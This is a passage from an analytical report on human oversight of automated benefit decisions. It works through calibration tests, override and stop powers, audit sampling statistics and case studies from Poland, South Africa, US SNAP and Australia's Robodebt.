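The draft suggests mixing people the algorithm didn't select with those it did, so that reviewers can't blindly trust the selection. Canada's visa department did this with its redirected sample. At the hypothetical agency, however, a sample of 6,000 would raise the share of caseworkers' files that are eligible only from 53% to 59%.

To bring the share back to 80%, the agency would have to send caseworkers all 60,000 high-scoring cases, leaving none to automate. Mixing in only some of them can keep caseworkers unsure which files the system deferred, but it can't remove the statistical basis for suspicion. Even that uncertainty lasts only if the files look alike, and a reason on the screen would show which cases were deferred. For each file, the agency therefore has to choose between giving the reason and hiding the deferral, or reveal the reason only after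 the caseworker has made a first assessment.

The high-scoring cases mixed in at random also help to estimate how often caseworkers wrongly refuse people. About 2% of high-scoring applicants are ineligible, so if caseworkers refuse 5% of the mixed-in cases, they are probably refusing at least 3% of these applicants wrongly. They may well be treating the deferred applicants at least as harshly.

### How much time to allow

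Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns that less time makes human review less meaningful. It is also wary of daily targets. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

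Automatic approval makes old time targets misleading. Suppose that before the launch, the invented agency's caseworkers spent 20 minutes on each of the 60,000 easy files and 45 minutes on each of the 40,000 others, an average of 30 minutes. After the launch, only the 45-minute files remain. A manager who keeps the 30-minute target gives caseworkers a third less time than these files need, without changing any rule.

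The system removes 60% of the files but only 40% of the work, cutting total reading time from 50,000 hours a year to 30,000. An agency that cuts its staff by 60% will have 20,000 hours for 30,000 hours of work. Its caseworkers will look for shortcuts, and a convenient one is to treat a deferral as a reason to refuse. Mixing in 6,000 easy cases adds another 2,000 hours, which the agency should budget for from the start.

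The work also becomes more tiring because every file is now difficult. To keep review from becoming routine, the draft tool proposes varying how the system presents cases and adding control questions. Random cases would also help by giving caseworkers an occasional easy file.

### How to test the staff

The agency can check its caseworkers by comparing their approval rate in each score band with the share of applicants that experienced colleagues found eligible when they tested calibration without seeing any scores. If those colleagues found 88% eligible between 0.90 and 0.95 and caseworkers approve only 75%, about 1,950 people a year may be wrongly refused. Many organizations would instead count how often reviewers overrule the system. The Dutch draft includes this measure, along with planting errors to see whether anyone notices them, according to PPC Land (2025). But in a threshold design,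 deferred cases come without a recommendation, so reviewers have nothing to overrule.

The draft also describes "cognitive forcing", in which a reviewer decides several cases before seeing the algorithm's output, and the organization then compares the two sets of results. The comparison shows whether the reviewer can still decide cases without the algorithm. That skill matters more as automatic approval covers more cases, because new caseworkers may never see an ordinary application from start to finish. They learn what a claim looks like from the remaining cases, in which nearly half of the applicants are ineligible.

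An agency can run an experiment to measure how much the deferral itself influences caseworkers. It takes closed cases of people it knows to be eligible, removes their names, and gives copies of each file to different caseworkers. Half of the copies carry a note that the system deferred the case. Suppose caseworkers refuse 14% of the files with the note and 8% of those without it. Among the 21,200 eligible people in the deferred pile, that difference of six percentage points would mean about 1,270 additional wrongful refusals a year.

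A test with 100 files in each group would be too small. The 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 15 percentage points, so the agency couldn't tell whether the note had any effect. It would need a little over 400 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. At 45 minutes per file, that is more than 600 hours of work, or about 2% of the time caseworkers spend on deferred cases in a year.

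The agency could use planted errors to test separately whether caseworkers check the software's inputs. It could insert a closed file in which the software has misread a €1,600 pay stub as €1,900, and count how many caseworkers open the image of the stub. If few do, the likely remedy is to change the screen, such as by placing the image next to the figure, or to allow more time per file. Disciplining the caseworkers who missed the error would teach the others to look out for test files.

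## Giving people the power to override, stop and appeal

Caseworkers can overrule the software in any deferred case, but the invented agency's 60,000 automatic approvals a year stand until someone notices a problem.

### Four powers that "override" can mean

An agency that promises human override may have any of four powers in mind.

| Power | Who holds it | What prompts its use | Can it reach an approval nobody has seen? |
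|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one output before it takes effect | Caseworker, or a supervisor if there is a delay before payment | An open file, a tip or an alert | Only during the delay, and only if something points to the case |
| Reversing one output afterwards | An official with legal authority to revoke the benefit | An audit, a renewal or a report from outside | Only after someone finds it, usually when money has already gone out |
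| Pausing the whole system | The supervisor of automatic approvals | A pattern, such as a rising error rate | It prevents later ones but leaves earlier ones in place |
| Having a person decide again | The applicant | Dissatisfaction with the result | Only if the recipient asks |

The agency approves 240 applications a day, based on 250 working days a year, so delaying the first payment by three working days would keep 720 approvals waiting at any moment. If someone phones to say that an employer is selling false wage records, the supervisor can search those 720 files and hold the ones that name the employer. Without the call, she has no reason to pick one file over another. The delay would also make 58,800 eligible people a year wait three working days longer.

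Reversing an approval is riskier for the applicant than granting it was. Suppose a software update causes the system to misread one employer's pay stubs, and it approves 300 applications based on the wrong income figures. Reversing all 300 approvals at once would take money from people who still qualify under the correct figures, without anyone having considered their circumstances. Even if the agency approves applications automatically, it may therefore still need a person to review each case before reversing an approval.

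Of the four, only a pause works when nobody knows which approvals are wrong. To use it, the supervisor needs only a good reason to think that too many are wrong.

An applicant gets a new decision only if the person she reaches can change the result, rather than just read the software's answer back to her over the phone.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a person can oversee a system effectively, and treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Critics such as Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubt that people can do what oversight policies expect of them. The conditions at least help show where a particular arrangement fails.

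The supervisor of automatic approvals must first have causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a benefits agency, a pseudo-option might be a "reverse" command that adds a note to the file while the monthly payment continues. The EDPS gives a British example from 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

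The second condition, epistemic access, means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. How much the supervisor needs to know depends on which power she is using. To pause approvals for self-employed people, she needs a recent error rate for that group but doesn't need to know about individual applicants. To reverse one approval, she needs the file. If an easy file takes 20 minutes to read, one day's 240 approvals would take 80 hours, and one person working seven hours would get through 21 of them. She could therefore be well placed to stop the system without being able to correct most of its individual decisions.

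Sterz and colleagues call the third condition self-control, which means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. This requires attention as well as freedom. Attention is hard to keep up here because 49 out of 50 automatic approvals are correct. Someone who reads 21 random files a day and recognizes every mistake will find one about every two or three days. The EDPS calls this condition agency and puts more weight on fear, since operators may not change an output because they expect trouble if it turns out to have been right.

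Last, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks and gives other interests their proper weight. An official whose performance target is the average waiting time has a reason not to pause anything. Staff on Australia's Robodebt program, which used automated income matching to demand money back from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, faced similar pressure. According to the EDPS, they were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management wanted volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. Better job design may therefore help a little, but it won't remove a conflict between the official's duty and her target.

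Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. Conversely, if the agency gives the supervisor a title but no working controls or files, it shouldn't blame her for the 1,200 wrongful approvals. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than participants who had one. A supervisor without a meaningful choice may well stop looking for problems.

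### The European checklist

In 2026, the EDPS turned some of these ideas into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, so an agency that meets every item could still break the AI Act. But it is more concrete than Article 14 about what the people in charge need.

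The EDPS wants the operator's task description to state explicitly that she may override the system's decisions. For automatic approvals, the description should say whether she may reverse an approval herself, hold a payment, or exclude a type of case. The EDPS also recommends a formal procedure, including a way to break the tie, for when a person disagrees with a decision the system made with high confidence. This covers every dispute about an automatic approval, because the system approved nothing below 0.95. A sensible tie-breaker would keep the payment on hold for a day or two while a second official reads the file. If payments have already started, they should continue until that official has decided.

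The checklist's most useful provision gives operators "stop-the-line" authority, an idea adapted from factories. They should be able to pause or halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem. Suspicion should be enough because proof usually arrives weeks later. The agency could extend this authority to caseworkers, who may be the first to notice that three people renewing their benefit all had the same misread pay stub. It should also allow smaller pauses, because a supervisor who can only stop all 240 approvals a day or none will wait too long.

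The EDPS recommends limiting supervisors' workload with a maximum quota for each shift and giving them no other tasks during oversight. The second recommendation is easy to neglect. If a supervisor also decides deferred cases, she will have a queue of people asking where their money is, but nobody will be waiting for her to check the automatic approvals. She will end up spending less time on oversight, even though nobody decided to reduce it.

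The logging items require the agency to record and analyze all overrides and to include favorable outcomes when it samples its logs. In an approve-only system every automatic outcome is favorable, so an agency that logged only problems would have almost nothing to examine. The EDPS also lists the frequency of overrides and the rate at which operators detect errors as possible performance measures.

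Logging overrides can discourage people from making them. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output in place if they doubt they can explain the change well. An agency can reduce this effect by asking reviewers to write as much to justify leaving an approval in place as to justify reversing it.

### Poland's unused override

From 2014 to 2019, job centers across Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Software calculated each person's profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most regular programs.

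Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the profile on the screen but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The option worked, and 49.3% of counsellors had used it at least once, so their reluctance to use it must have had causes other than a technical fault.

Counsellors had to type a justification only when they changed a profile. The ministry could see every change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded them all. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff mostly lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

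Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. That left about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. Writing even a short justification would have taken as long as asking several questions.

But the override rate understates how much people influenced the results. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 answers, and homelessness wasn't among them. Some counsellors entered "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring would have produced. None of this counted as an override, and it didn't always help the job seeker. In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), the same researchers found that staff who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated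 to overrule it and instead worked around it.

Job seekers in Poland could not appeal their profiles, and some didn't know they had been profiled. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 on different grounds, because the government had decided what data the tool would use and parliament should have decided that by statute. The government then moved to abolish the profiles by December 2019.

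Under the same rules, the hypothetical agency's supervisor would probably reverse even fewer decisions than the Polish counsellors did, because they met the people whose profiles they could change and she has never spoken to the applicants.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows what can happen when the main safeguard is an appeal. The government introduced the grant, now R370 (about $23) a month, in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. April 2022 regulations allowed only online applications. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and that in many cases the regulations treated its result as definitive.

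Unlike the invented agency's software, this system refused people. One of its income tests checked whether any money had arrived in the applicant's account, so a loan from a cousin or money held for someone else could count as income. A caseworker might have cleared this up with one question. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review such checks miss how people with informal livelihoods live.

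The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new application process, but the regulations also governed who qualified, so the software can't account for all of it.

Refused applicants could appeal, but only online, so people without a phone or internet access faced the same obstacle as when they applied. What the reviewer could consider mattered just as much. She can correct the mistake about the cousin's loan only if she may ask what the deposit was for and accept evidence about it. If she has to treat the bank check as settled, she will reach the same result as the software.

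According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which challenged the grant's rules in court, put the databases' wrongful exclusion error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly refused, about 330 of every 1,000 appeals would have been valid, and the process would have upheld at most ten of them. Both figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the error rate among people who appeal may differ from the general one. Still, a 99% rejection rate would be reassuring only if independent evidence showed that nearly all the original refusals were correct.

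In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to allow applications in person, increase the grant progressively, and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. Judge Leonard Twala also said that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*. If he was right, better-trained reviewers would not have been enough, because the system's purpose was at fault. Gaffley reads the judgment as requiring the state to monitor automated decisions to make sure they meet constitutional requirements, not as making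 such decisions unlawful in themselves.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by November 25. About 8 million people currently receive the grant, and the government has extended it until March 2028.

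### Why appeals reveal little about approvals

However badly the South African appeals worked, the people who were refused knew they had been refused and had a reason to complain. People whom software approves by mistake rarely have a reason to complain, and those who get slightly too little may not notice.

Suppose that, besides its 1,200 wrongful approvals, the invented agency's software pays 1,000 eligible people a little less than they are due. It has then made 2,200 mistakes, in nearly 4% of its approvals. If 5% of the underpaid people notice and ask for a review, and nobody else does, the agency receives 50 requests, or one for every 1,200 automatic approvals. Suppose also that caseworkers refuse 19,000 people and that 10% of them appeal. That makes 1,900 appeals, or one for every 21 decisions by caseworkers. A manager who compared these rates in the agency's records could easily conclude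 that the software is almost 60 times as reliable as the staff, even though the rates show hardly anything about how often the caseworkers were wrong.

The few complaints that arrive are still worth reading closely. They can't establish an error rate, but if 12 of 50 complaints concern pay stubs from the same employer, the supervisor has good reason to stop automatically approving claims from that employer's workers and to look for other claims with the same problem.

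An agency can also make mistakes easier to notice by listing the income, household members and deductions behind the calculation in the award letter, not just the amount. The mother whose €1,600 pay stub was recorded as €1,900 could then see the error herself. The EDPS recommends simple feedback forms and anonymous ways to report errors, and advises organizations to tell people what changed as a result.

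Overpaid recipients need a reason to speak up. The agency could promise that anyone who reports a mistake within two months of the first payment won't have to repay anything. For a family wrongly receiving €300 a month, the agency would write off €600 instead of discovering a €4,200 overpayment after 14 months. People who lied on their forms won't use the amnesty, and many honest people will never realize that they don't qualify for the benefit. An amnesty can therefore end some overpayments sooner, but the agency still won't know how many others there are.

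People who suspect that their award is too low may also be afraid to ask for a new decision if the reviewer could find another error and cut the award further. The agency should tell them in advance whether that can happen and, where the law allows, apply any reduction only to future payments.

### Testing whether the powers work

The agency can test most of these powers before it needs them. To test reversal, it can create a fictitious award with a known mistake, ask the supervisor to cancel it, and measure how long the payment system would take to withhold the money. If the next payment would have gone out anyway, the supervisor has no real power to reverse the award in time.

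The agency needs to practice stopping the system under ordinary conditions. Pausing automatic approval for one day would send caseworkers 240 extra files, adding 80 hours of reading to their usual 120 hours. They could catch up within a couple of weeks with some overtime. A one-month pause would add about 1,600 hours, which they could not absorb without more staff. A drill shows whether the stop works and how long the agency could manage with the system off, which the supervisor should know before an emergency.

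Appeals need a different test. The agency can give reviewers a fictitious case in which the software has counted a loan as income and the applicant has sent a letter from the lender. Reviewers who confirm the result without mentioning the letter either aren't allowed to consider new evidence or don't have time to read it, and the agency should ask them which.

It should also find out what happened to people who used their powers. If the last analyst who paused the system spent the following month defending herself to senior managers, her colleagues may be reluctant to pause it, even if their task description includes that power.

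Overrides are easy to count, but the count is easy to misread. In each of three hypothetical offices, staff review 10,000 outputs and override 50, a rate of 0.5%.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The override rate is the same in all three offices, even though office A has an accurate system and excellent reviewers, reviewers in office B miss 95% of the mistakes, and those in office C only do harm. The EDPS mentions a real case with this ambiguity, an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time, which could mean that the recommendations were good or that officers had stopped questioning them. In Poland the recorded override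 rate was misleading for a different reason, because counsellors changed results through the answers they entered.

A high rate of human intervention isn't proof of good oversight. In the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor, a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a faulty design and shouldn't be in production.

To interpret the rate, the agency needs people to examine a sample of outputs independently and identify which were wrong. Suppose experienced caseworkers check 1,000 automatic approvals, including any the supervisor has since reversed, and find that 20 were wrongful. If she had already reversed two of the 20, she is catching about a tenth of the mistakes. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the agency would need a larger sample to tell whether she is missing nearly all of the mistakes or only about two thirds.

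## Auditing approvals after they take effect

Suppose the hypothetical agency picks 10% of its 60,000 automatic approvals at random and has experienced caseworkers examine all 6,000. If they make no mistakes, they will find about 120 of the 1,200 wrongful approvals. The agency can then estimate its error rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.4%. But the other 1,080 ineligible people keep receiving money that they may have to repay. The audit also doesn't help eligible people who get too little unless their files are in the sample.

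The agency can help some of the others by tracing the causes of the mistakes it finds. If 30 of the 120 occurred because the software misread one employer's pay stubs, there are probably about 300 such cases among the 60,000, and a search for the employer's name should find most of them. This doesn't work for mistakes that leave no trace in the records, such as an applicant forgetting to mention that her partner had moved in.

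### How many files to examine

Auditing 6,000 files at 20 minutes each takes 2,000 hours. A sample of 600 takes 200 hours and would contain about 12 errors, which gives the same estimate of 2%. However, the confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 3.5%, or between about 600 and 2,100 wrongful approvals a year. Auditing ten times as many files narrows the interval only to about a third of its width, because precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

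The smaller sample is enough to show that the overall error rate is below 5%, but it is too small to reveal much about a small group. Suppose seasonal workers make up 1% of approvals and 20% of their approvals are wrongful. A sample of 600 approvals will contain about six of theirs. If it contains exactly six, the chance of finding at least one error among them is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the agency found one error in the six, the interval for the group's error rate would still run from below 1% to 64%.

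The agency could instead examine 200 seasonal workers and 400 other people. It would then find about 40 errors among the seasonal workers, which gives an interval of about 15% to 26% for their error rate. To estimate the overall rate, it must weight the seasonal workers at their true share of 1%. If it combined the two groups without weighting, it would report an error rate of about 8% instead of 2%.

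A sudden change also takes longer to detect with a small sample. Suppose a software update triples the error rate from 2% to 6%. An audit of 600 files a year covers 50 a month, so it would typically find one error a month before the update and three after it. If the supervisor investigates whenever a month has at least three errors, she has about a 42% chance of missing the change in its first month. When the error rate hasn't changed, she will still investigate about one month in 13. With 500 files a month, the errors would rise from about 10 to 30, which is hard to miss.

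### Random and targeted samples

Auditors find more mistakes per hour if they choose suspicious files. Among 600 approvals with conflicting income records, they might find 60 wrongful ones, compared with 12 in a random sample of 600. But the agency can't estimate its overall error rate from these suspicious files. If it applied their 10% error rate to all 60,000 approvals, it would expect 6,000 wrongful ones, five times the true number. A targeted search also finds only the kinds of mistakes its designers thought of.

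The agency needs a random sample to measure errors and a separate targeted search to correct more of them. It should not combine the results of the two. Auditors must not replace a difficult file in the random sample with an easier one, because difficult files probably contain more mistakes.

### When to audit and how to decide

Auditing early limits how much money is wrongly paid. If the agency examines a sample every week and finishes within a month, a family wrongly receiving €300 a month will have received one payment, or perhaps two. If it waits until the end of the year, the average approval in the sample is six months old, and the family has typically received about €1,800. Canada's visa department avoids this delay by having officers review its redirected sample before the decision.

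Some evidence arrives late. A fisherman's annual income may be known only after the tax year ends, so an auditor who checks his February pay stubs in March could uphold a wrongful approval. The agency should re-examine part of each sample a year later. It should also record separately whether the approval was correct when the system made it and whether the payment is correct now. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* points out that reviewers of US food aid look at a particular month, so a change in a family's circumstances can count as an error even if the original decision was correct. Counting errors this way helps track misspent money but is a poor measure of how well the software decides.

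Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 70% of the wrongful approvals among the 6,000 files and mistakenly flag 1% of the correct ones. They would flag 143 cases, of which 84 are real errors and 59 are not. The resulting error rate of 2.4% is close to the true rate of 2%, but 41% of the people flagged are eligible. If the agency stopped payments based on the audit alone, 59 people would lose benefits they were entitled to.

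As in the calibration test, auditors should decide each case without seeing the score, and they shouldn't see the outcome either. The agency also has to mix in deferred files, or the auditors will know that the system approved every case they review. A second auditor should then decide the cases on which the first auditor and the software disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the software. She should also read some of the files on which they agreed, since both may have missed the same mistake.

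### Why refusals need an audit too

An agency that audits only approvals can improve its audit results by refusing more people. If 5% of caseworkers' 19,000 refusals are wrong, 950 eligible people get nothing, but none of them appear in an audit of approvals. A random sample of 600 refusals would contain about 30 of them.

The agency also needs to audit a sample of all deferred cases, including those that caseworkers approved, to keep its calibration table up to date. Without this sample, it can't fairly compare the software's decisions with those of its staff.

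### Stopping automatic approval when the evidence is too old

In most agencies, automatic approval continues until someone decides to stop it. Deng reverses this for financial fraud, so that automation continues only while recent audits support it. The procedure has seven steps in each period:

1. Select cases for audit at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Use only the audits whose results have arrived.
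3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen before anyone saw the errors, and calculate the average age of the evidence.
4. Calculate an upper bound for the error rate and add an allowance for the age of the evidence. The threshold passes only if the sum is within the error limit.
5. Use the most permissive thresholds that pass, one for automatic approval and one for automatic blocking. If no threshold passes for one of these actions, stop that action.
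6. If the two ranges overlap, stop automatic blocking for that period.
7. Send everything else to people, and count audits of automated cases as part of their workload.

A benefits agency that never refuses applications automatically can leave out the steps about blocking.

To calculate the upper bound, let n be the number of audits, q the share with errors and δ the accepted chance of passing a threshold that is really too risky. The bound is the largest p for which

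n × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] ≤ ln(1/δ).

The table applies this to the invented agency, with an error limit of 5% and δ = 0.05. As before, the agency assumes that its error rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points a month.

| Audits | Errors | Average age | Upper bound | Age allowance | Sum | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 5 months | 5.4% | 1 point | 6.4% | Stops |
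| 600 | 12 | 5 months | 3.7% | 1 point | 4.7% | Continues |
| 600 | 12 | 10 months | 3.7% | 2 points | 5.7% | Stops |
| 6,000 | 120 | 10 months | 2.5% | 2 points | 4.5% | Continues |

The auditors found an error rate of 2% in all four situations, but automatic approval may continue in only two of them. The full method is stricter than the version in this table because Deng divides δ among all the thresholds and periods tested.

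In one test on online payments, Deng's procedure used 6,643 audits, which were about 15 days old on average and included 85 errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 payments automatically in that period. Analysts had to decide the remaining 490 payments and audit 308 approved ones, for a total of 798 reviews. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (1.48%) were wrong.

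But this test included no allowance for age. The bound left a margin of only 0.094 percentage points, so the threshold would have failed if the organization had assumed that the error rate could rise by more than about 0.2 points a month. In a simulation where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the procedure wrongly authorized automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with half that allowance.

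Auditing more approvals can reduce analysts' total workload. In the payment data, analysts had to review 27% of all cases when the audit rate was 5%, but only 23% when it was 10%, because the extra evidence let the system approve more cases automatically. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised the workload to 38%.

### What carries over to benefits

Benefits agencies could use the main idea with little change. The official who sets the threshold would also set an error limit and an age allowance, and automatic approval would stop unless the audits supported it. The agency should also copy the shared count of reviews. If it promises 6,000 audits but gives caseworkers no time to do them, it will eventually lack the evidence it needs to continue automatic approval, and the system will send caseworkers thousands of extra applications.

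Deng's procedure limits the average error among all approved cases, which can hide a group with a high error rate just above the threshold, so the hypothetical agency should test each score band separately. Between 0.95 and 0.98, 4% of its approvals are wrongful. Adding one percentage point to allow for the age of the evidence leaves no room for sampling error under a 5% limit, so this band could not pass however many files the agency examined. The agency would need fresher evidence or would have to return these cases to caseworkers.

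Other parts are harder to apply to benefits. Cardholders often report fraudulent payments, but nobody reports most wrongful benefit approvals, so the agency has to pay for almost all its evidence. Deng also simulated the audits on existing data and treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so the tests don't show how auditors would behave when tired, or what happens when two of them disagree about whether a couple live together. Unlike a single card payment, a wrongful benefit continues every month, so stopping new approvals doesn't end the benefits already being paid.

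### How the United States audits food aid

States have long audited SNAP under a system called quality control. It mostly checks decisions by civil servants, but its design would also work for decisions by software.

*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online federal code (eCFR), requires two random samples, one of active cases, which are households receiving benefits, and one of decisions to deny, suspend or terminate benefits. States select about a twelfth of each sample every month and may not substitute one household for another. A state with 60,000 or more participating households must review at least 2,400 active cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute the resulting error rate on the basis of sample size. For denials, suspensions and terminations, the minimum is never more than 800 a year, or 680 with the same agreement.

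Reviewers check the household's circumstances and interview its members again. Federal staff then re-review some of the cases. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) gives the share as about a third, while USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* gives it as about half. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 for each of the 45,467 cases reviewed in fiscal year 2023. The invented agency's €50 review would be much less thorough.

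The program had 22.2 million households that year, so reviewers examined about one in 490. A USDA memo requires them to report every error, however small, to the staff who decide whether to pay the household more or demand money back. In January 2026, the West Virginia Office of Inspector General (2026) warned that recipients who don't cooperate with a review can lose their benefits. It reported 66 reviews of active cases and 17 incomplete ones where the recipient or someone else hadn't cooperated. Incomplete reviews also weaken the estimate, because these households may differ from the rest.

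SNAP's national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* reports that overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33. The rate is the sum of both kinds of error divided by all benefits paid. For fiscal year 2026, it excludes errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible. It can't be compared directly with the invented agency's 2%, which counts people rather than money and includes only wrongful approvals. Counting underpayments is a strength of the SNAP rate, because hardly anyone complains about them.

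### Penalties for payment errors

Under a 2025 law, the share of benefits that a state must pay from October 2027 depends on this rate. A state pays nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% if the rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. States with rates of 13.33% or more are exempt for the first two years.

The audit isn't precise enough to place states reliably in the 2-point bands that determine their penalties. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of a band. Using 2023 data, they find that chance alone could decide whether California paid nothing or more than $2 billion. An older set of penalties, still in force, accounts for this uncertainty better because it applies only if the lower end of a state's interval exceeds 105%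 of the national rate two years in a row.

An agency faces a similar choice when it uses audit results, and it should require evidence from the party that wants to act. It should punish a state or a vendor for a high error rate only if the lower end of the interval is above the limit. Before letting software keep approving applications, it should require the upper end to be below the limit, as Deng does.

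The penalties also don't count wrongful denials, because these don't raise a state's payment error rate. FRAC (2026) notes that a state could reach a rate of zero by denying every application. The case and procedural error rate separately measures errors in denials, suspensions and terminations, and was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024. But it doesn't affect what states pay under the new law, and in 2018 Congress ended the bonuses for good performance.

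FRAC overstates the 43.81% by treating it as the share of eligible people who were wrongly refused or cut off. The measure covers both wrong decisions and breaches of procedure, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It also misses some people who should have received benefits. For example, the state can record a correct denial when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for her interview.

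*Paying for Payment Errors* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, explains that a state gains from enrolling a household if the household's expected payment error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current error rate. If that rate is 9%, enrolling a salaried worker with an expected error of 3% lowers it, while enrolling a self-employed person with an expected error of 15% raises it, even if she is fully eligible. A state that tuned its software to minimize payment errors could unintentionally steer such people away.

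SNAP caseloads fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. The fall is consistent with states' incentive to refuse people, but doesn't prove that the incentive caused it, because eligibility rules also became stricter. *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (Henderson, 2026) reports that congressional agriculture leaders released a farm bill on December 6, 2026 that would delay the cost sharing by two years. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman, 2026) had argued against a delay because it would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. A delay would give states time to reduce their errors, but they would have the same incentive to refuse people once the delay ended.

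### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a later check can be much less accurate than the payments it examines. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It began as a pilot in 2015, and the government expanded it in later budgets, according to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

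The scheme averaged a person's yearly income by spreading it evenly over the year, then compared the result with the income she had reported while on benefits. Professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the difference became the basis for a debt.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Her yearly income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. That average would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits, although every payment she received was correct.

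Her benefit depended on information that was in her fortnightly reports but not in the yearly total. The mismatch was at most a reason to ask for her payslips, but the scheme treated it as evidence of a debt. She then had to show that the debt was wrong, perhaps with records from a job she had left years before.

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 final report, it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

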